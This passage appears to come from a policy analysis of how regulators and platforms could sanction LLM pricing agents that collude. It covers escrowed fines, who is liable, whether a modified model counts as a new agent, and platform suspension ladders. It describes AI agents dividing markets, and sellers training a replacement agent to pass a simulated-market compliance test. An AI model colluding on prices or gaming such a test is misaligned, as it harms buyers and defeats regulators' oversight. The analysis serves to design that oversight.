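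As a compromise, an authority could let the software immediately take any action that the authority can reverse. The software could send a warning after one flag and, after several, require the seller to pay the fine into a separate account until a court decides who gets the money. The RealPage judgment already uses a similar arrangement on a small scale, requiring the company to put disputed monitoring costs in escrow until the dispute is resolved. An LLM agent that received the deduction in its profit data would respond within a round, while its owner would keep the right to a hearing. The seller would still lose the use of its money in the meantime, so the fines would have to be modest until a court had confirmed the rules.

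A right of appeal can also correct errors that the detector makes repeatedly. For example, a firm that specialises for cost reasons could present its accounts at a hearing as evidence of those reasons.

### Who should pay, and what counts as the same agent

The seller is the obvious party to fine because it keeps the profit and controls the agent. Prompers and colleagues expect authorities to ask whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented what its algorithm did, and whether it had suitable controls. A shop that bought a pricing tool and left the settings alone may have a reasonable defence.

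Vendors can be liable too. In 2015 the EU's highest court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised cartels in markets where it sold nothing. The Willow Bridge settlement puts pressure on vendors through the buyer. To use pricing software from any vendor other than RealPage, the landlord must get a certificate from that vendor that the product meets the settlement's data rules.

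A fine on the vendor alone would rarely be enough if it were based on the vendor's own sales. Suppose a vendor charges both firms in the two-product market 1 percent of their sales, or 84 a round in total. A fine of 30 percent of that would be 25, while the firms gain 711 from dividing the market. They could reimburse the vendor for the fine and still keep most of their gain.

The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know which of its customers compete with each other, and it controls neither the prompt nor the market data. It could reduce the problem through training, since models differ greatly in how readily they collude. But fining the developer for every customer's prices would mostly encourage it to write terms of use that ban using the model to set prices. It seems better to fine the seller and let the seller claim the money back from a vendor or developer that misdescribed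 its product.

Idowu and colleagues raise the deeper problem that nobody can reliably identify which of a model's weights or training episodes produced a collusive price, or whether the agent meant to coordinate. They worry that penalties would then be arbitrary, or would punish a company for behaviour it never programmed. The law can avoid part of this problem, because abuse of dominance doesn't require intent and a firm is responsible for its tools. But a firm held responsible still needs to know what to fix, and if it can't find the cause, it may only be able to replace the agent.

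The replacement could be a near copy of the sanctioned agent, and there is no accepted standard for when a modified model becomes a different one. This hardly matters for fines and conduct rules. The RealPage judgment binds the company and its successors and covers any software that generates rental prices, so it would also apply to a new model.

An authority that suspends an agent needs a way to decide whether the seller's new agent is different enough from the old one to be allowed to trade. It could run the new agent, with its actual prompt and data, through the simulated market in which the old one colluded. This would be a better test than comparing the two models' parameters, since a small change in parameters can alter behaviour and a large one can leave it the same. Sellers could train an agent to pass, so the authority would have to vary the simulated market and keep monitoring real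 prices afterwards.

### A ladder run by a platform

An online marketplace could introduce graduated sanctions through its contracts with sellers. It already holds the data, can suspend an account within minutes, and wouldn't have to prove that sellers had agreed to collude if the contract banned certain pricing patterns. Idowu and colleagues outline three levels of exclusion for such platforms: a probationary pool with limited trading partners and closer scrutiny, removal for a fixed period, and a permanent ban. A platform could also attach a seller's record to a verified business, which would make it harder for an excluded seller to return under a new account.

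A marketplace platform's incentive to stop collusion depends on demand. Most marketplaces take a percentage of sales. In the two-product market, total sales are 9,289 a round under competition and 8,400 under market division, so a platform that charged 15 percent would lose 133 a round to collusion, leaving aside any effect of the charge on prices. If buyers have few alternatives and buy almost as much at higher prices, the platform would earn more from collusion and have little reason to stop it.

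Many platforms also sell their own products, so they would be judging their competitors. If such a platform is dominant, suspending a competitor could itself be an abuse of dominance. Sellers have some protection under a 2019 EU regulation, which the Commission proposed to repeal in 2025. It requires platforms to give reasons when they suspend a business and to let the business contest the decision through an internal complaints process. This is more protection than the experimental ladder offers, but the platform still decides the complaint.

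A platform might itself break competition law by using the ladder. In the experiment, each firm's notices included its rival's standing. On a real platform, competitors could use this information to see when one of them was under pressure to cut its prices. The milder form of suspension carries a further risk in California, where AB 325 bans coercing someone to adopt the recommendation of a common pricing algorithm. A platform could come close to doing this if it used competitors' data to calculate a price and then forced a suspended seller to charge it. The statute has no exception for prices meant to be competitive, so a platform would be safer limiting what the seller's agent can see and letting the seller set the price.
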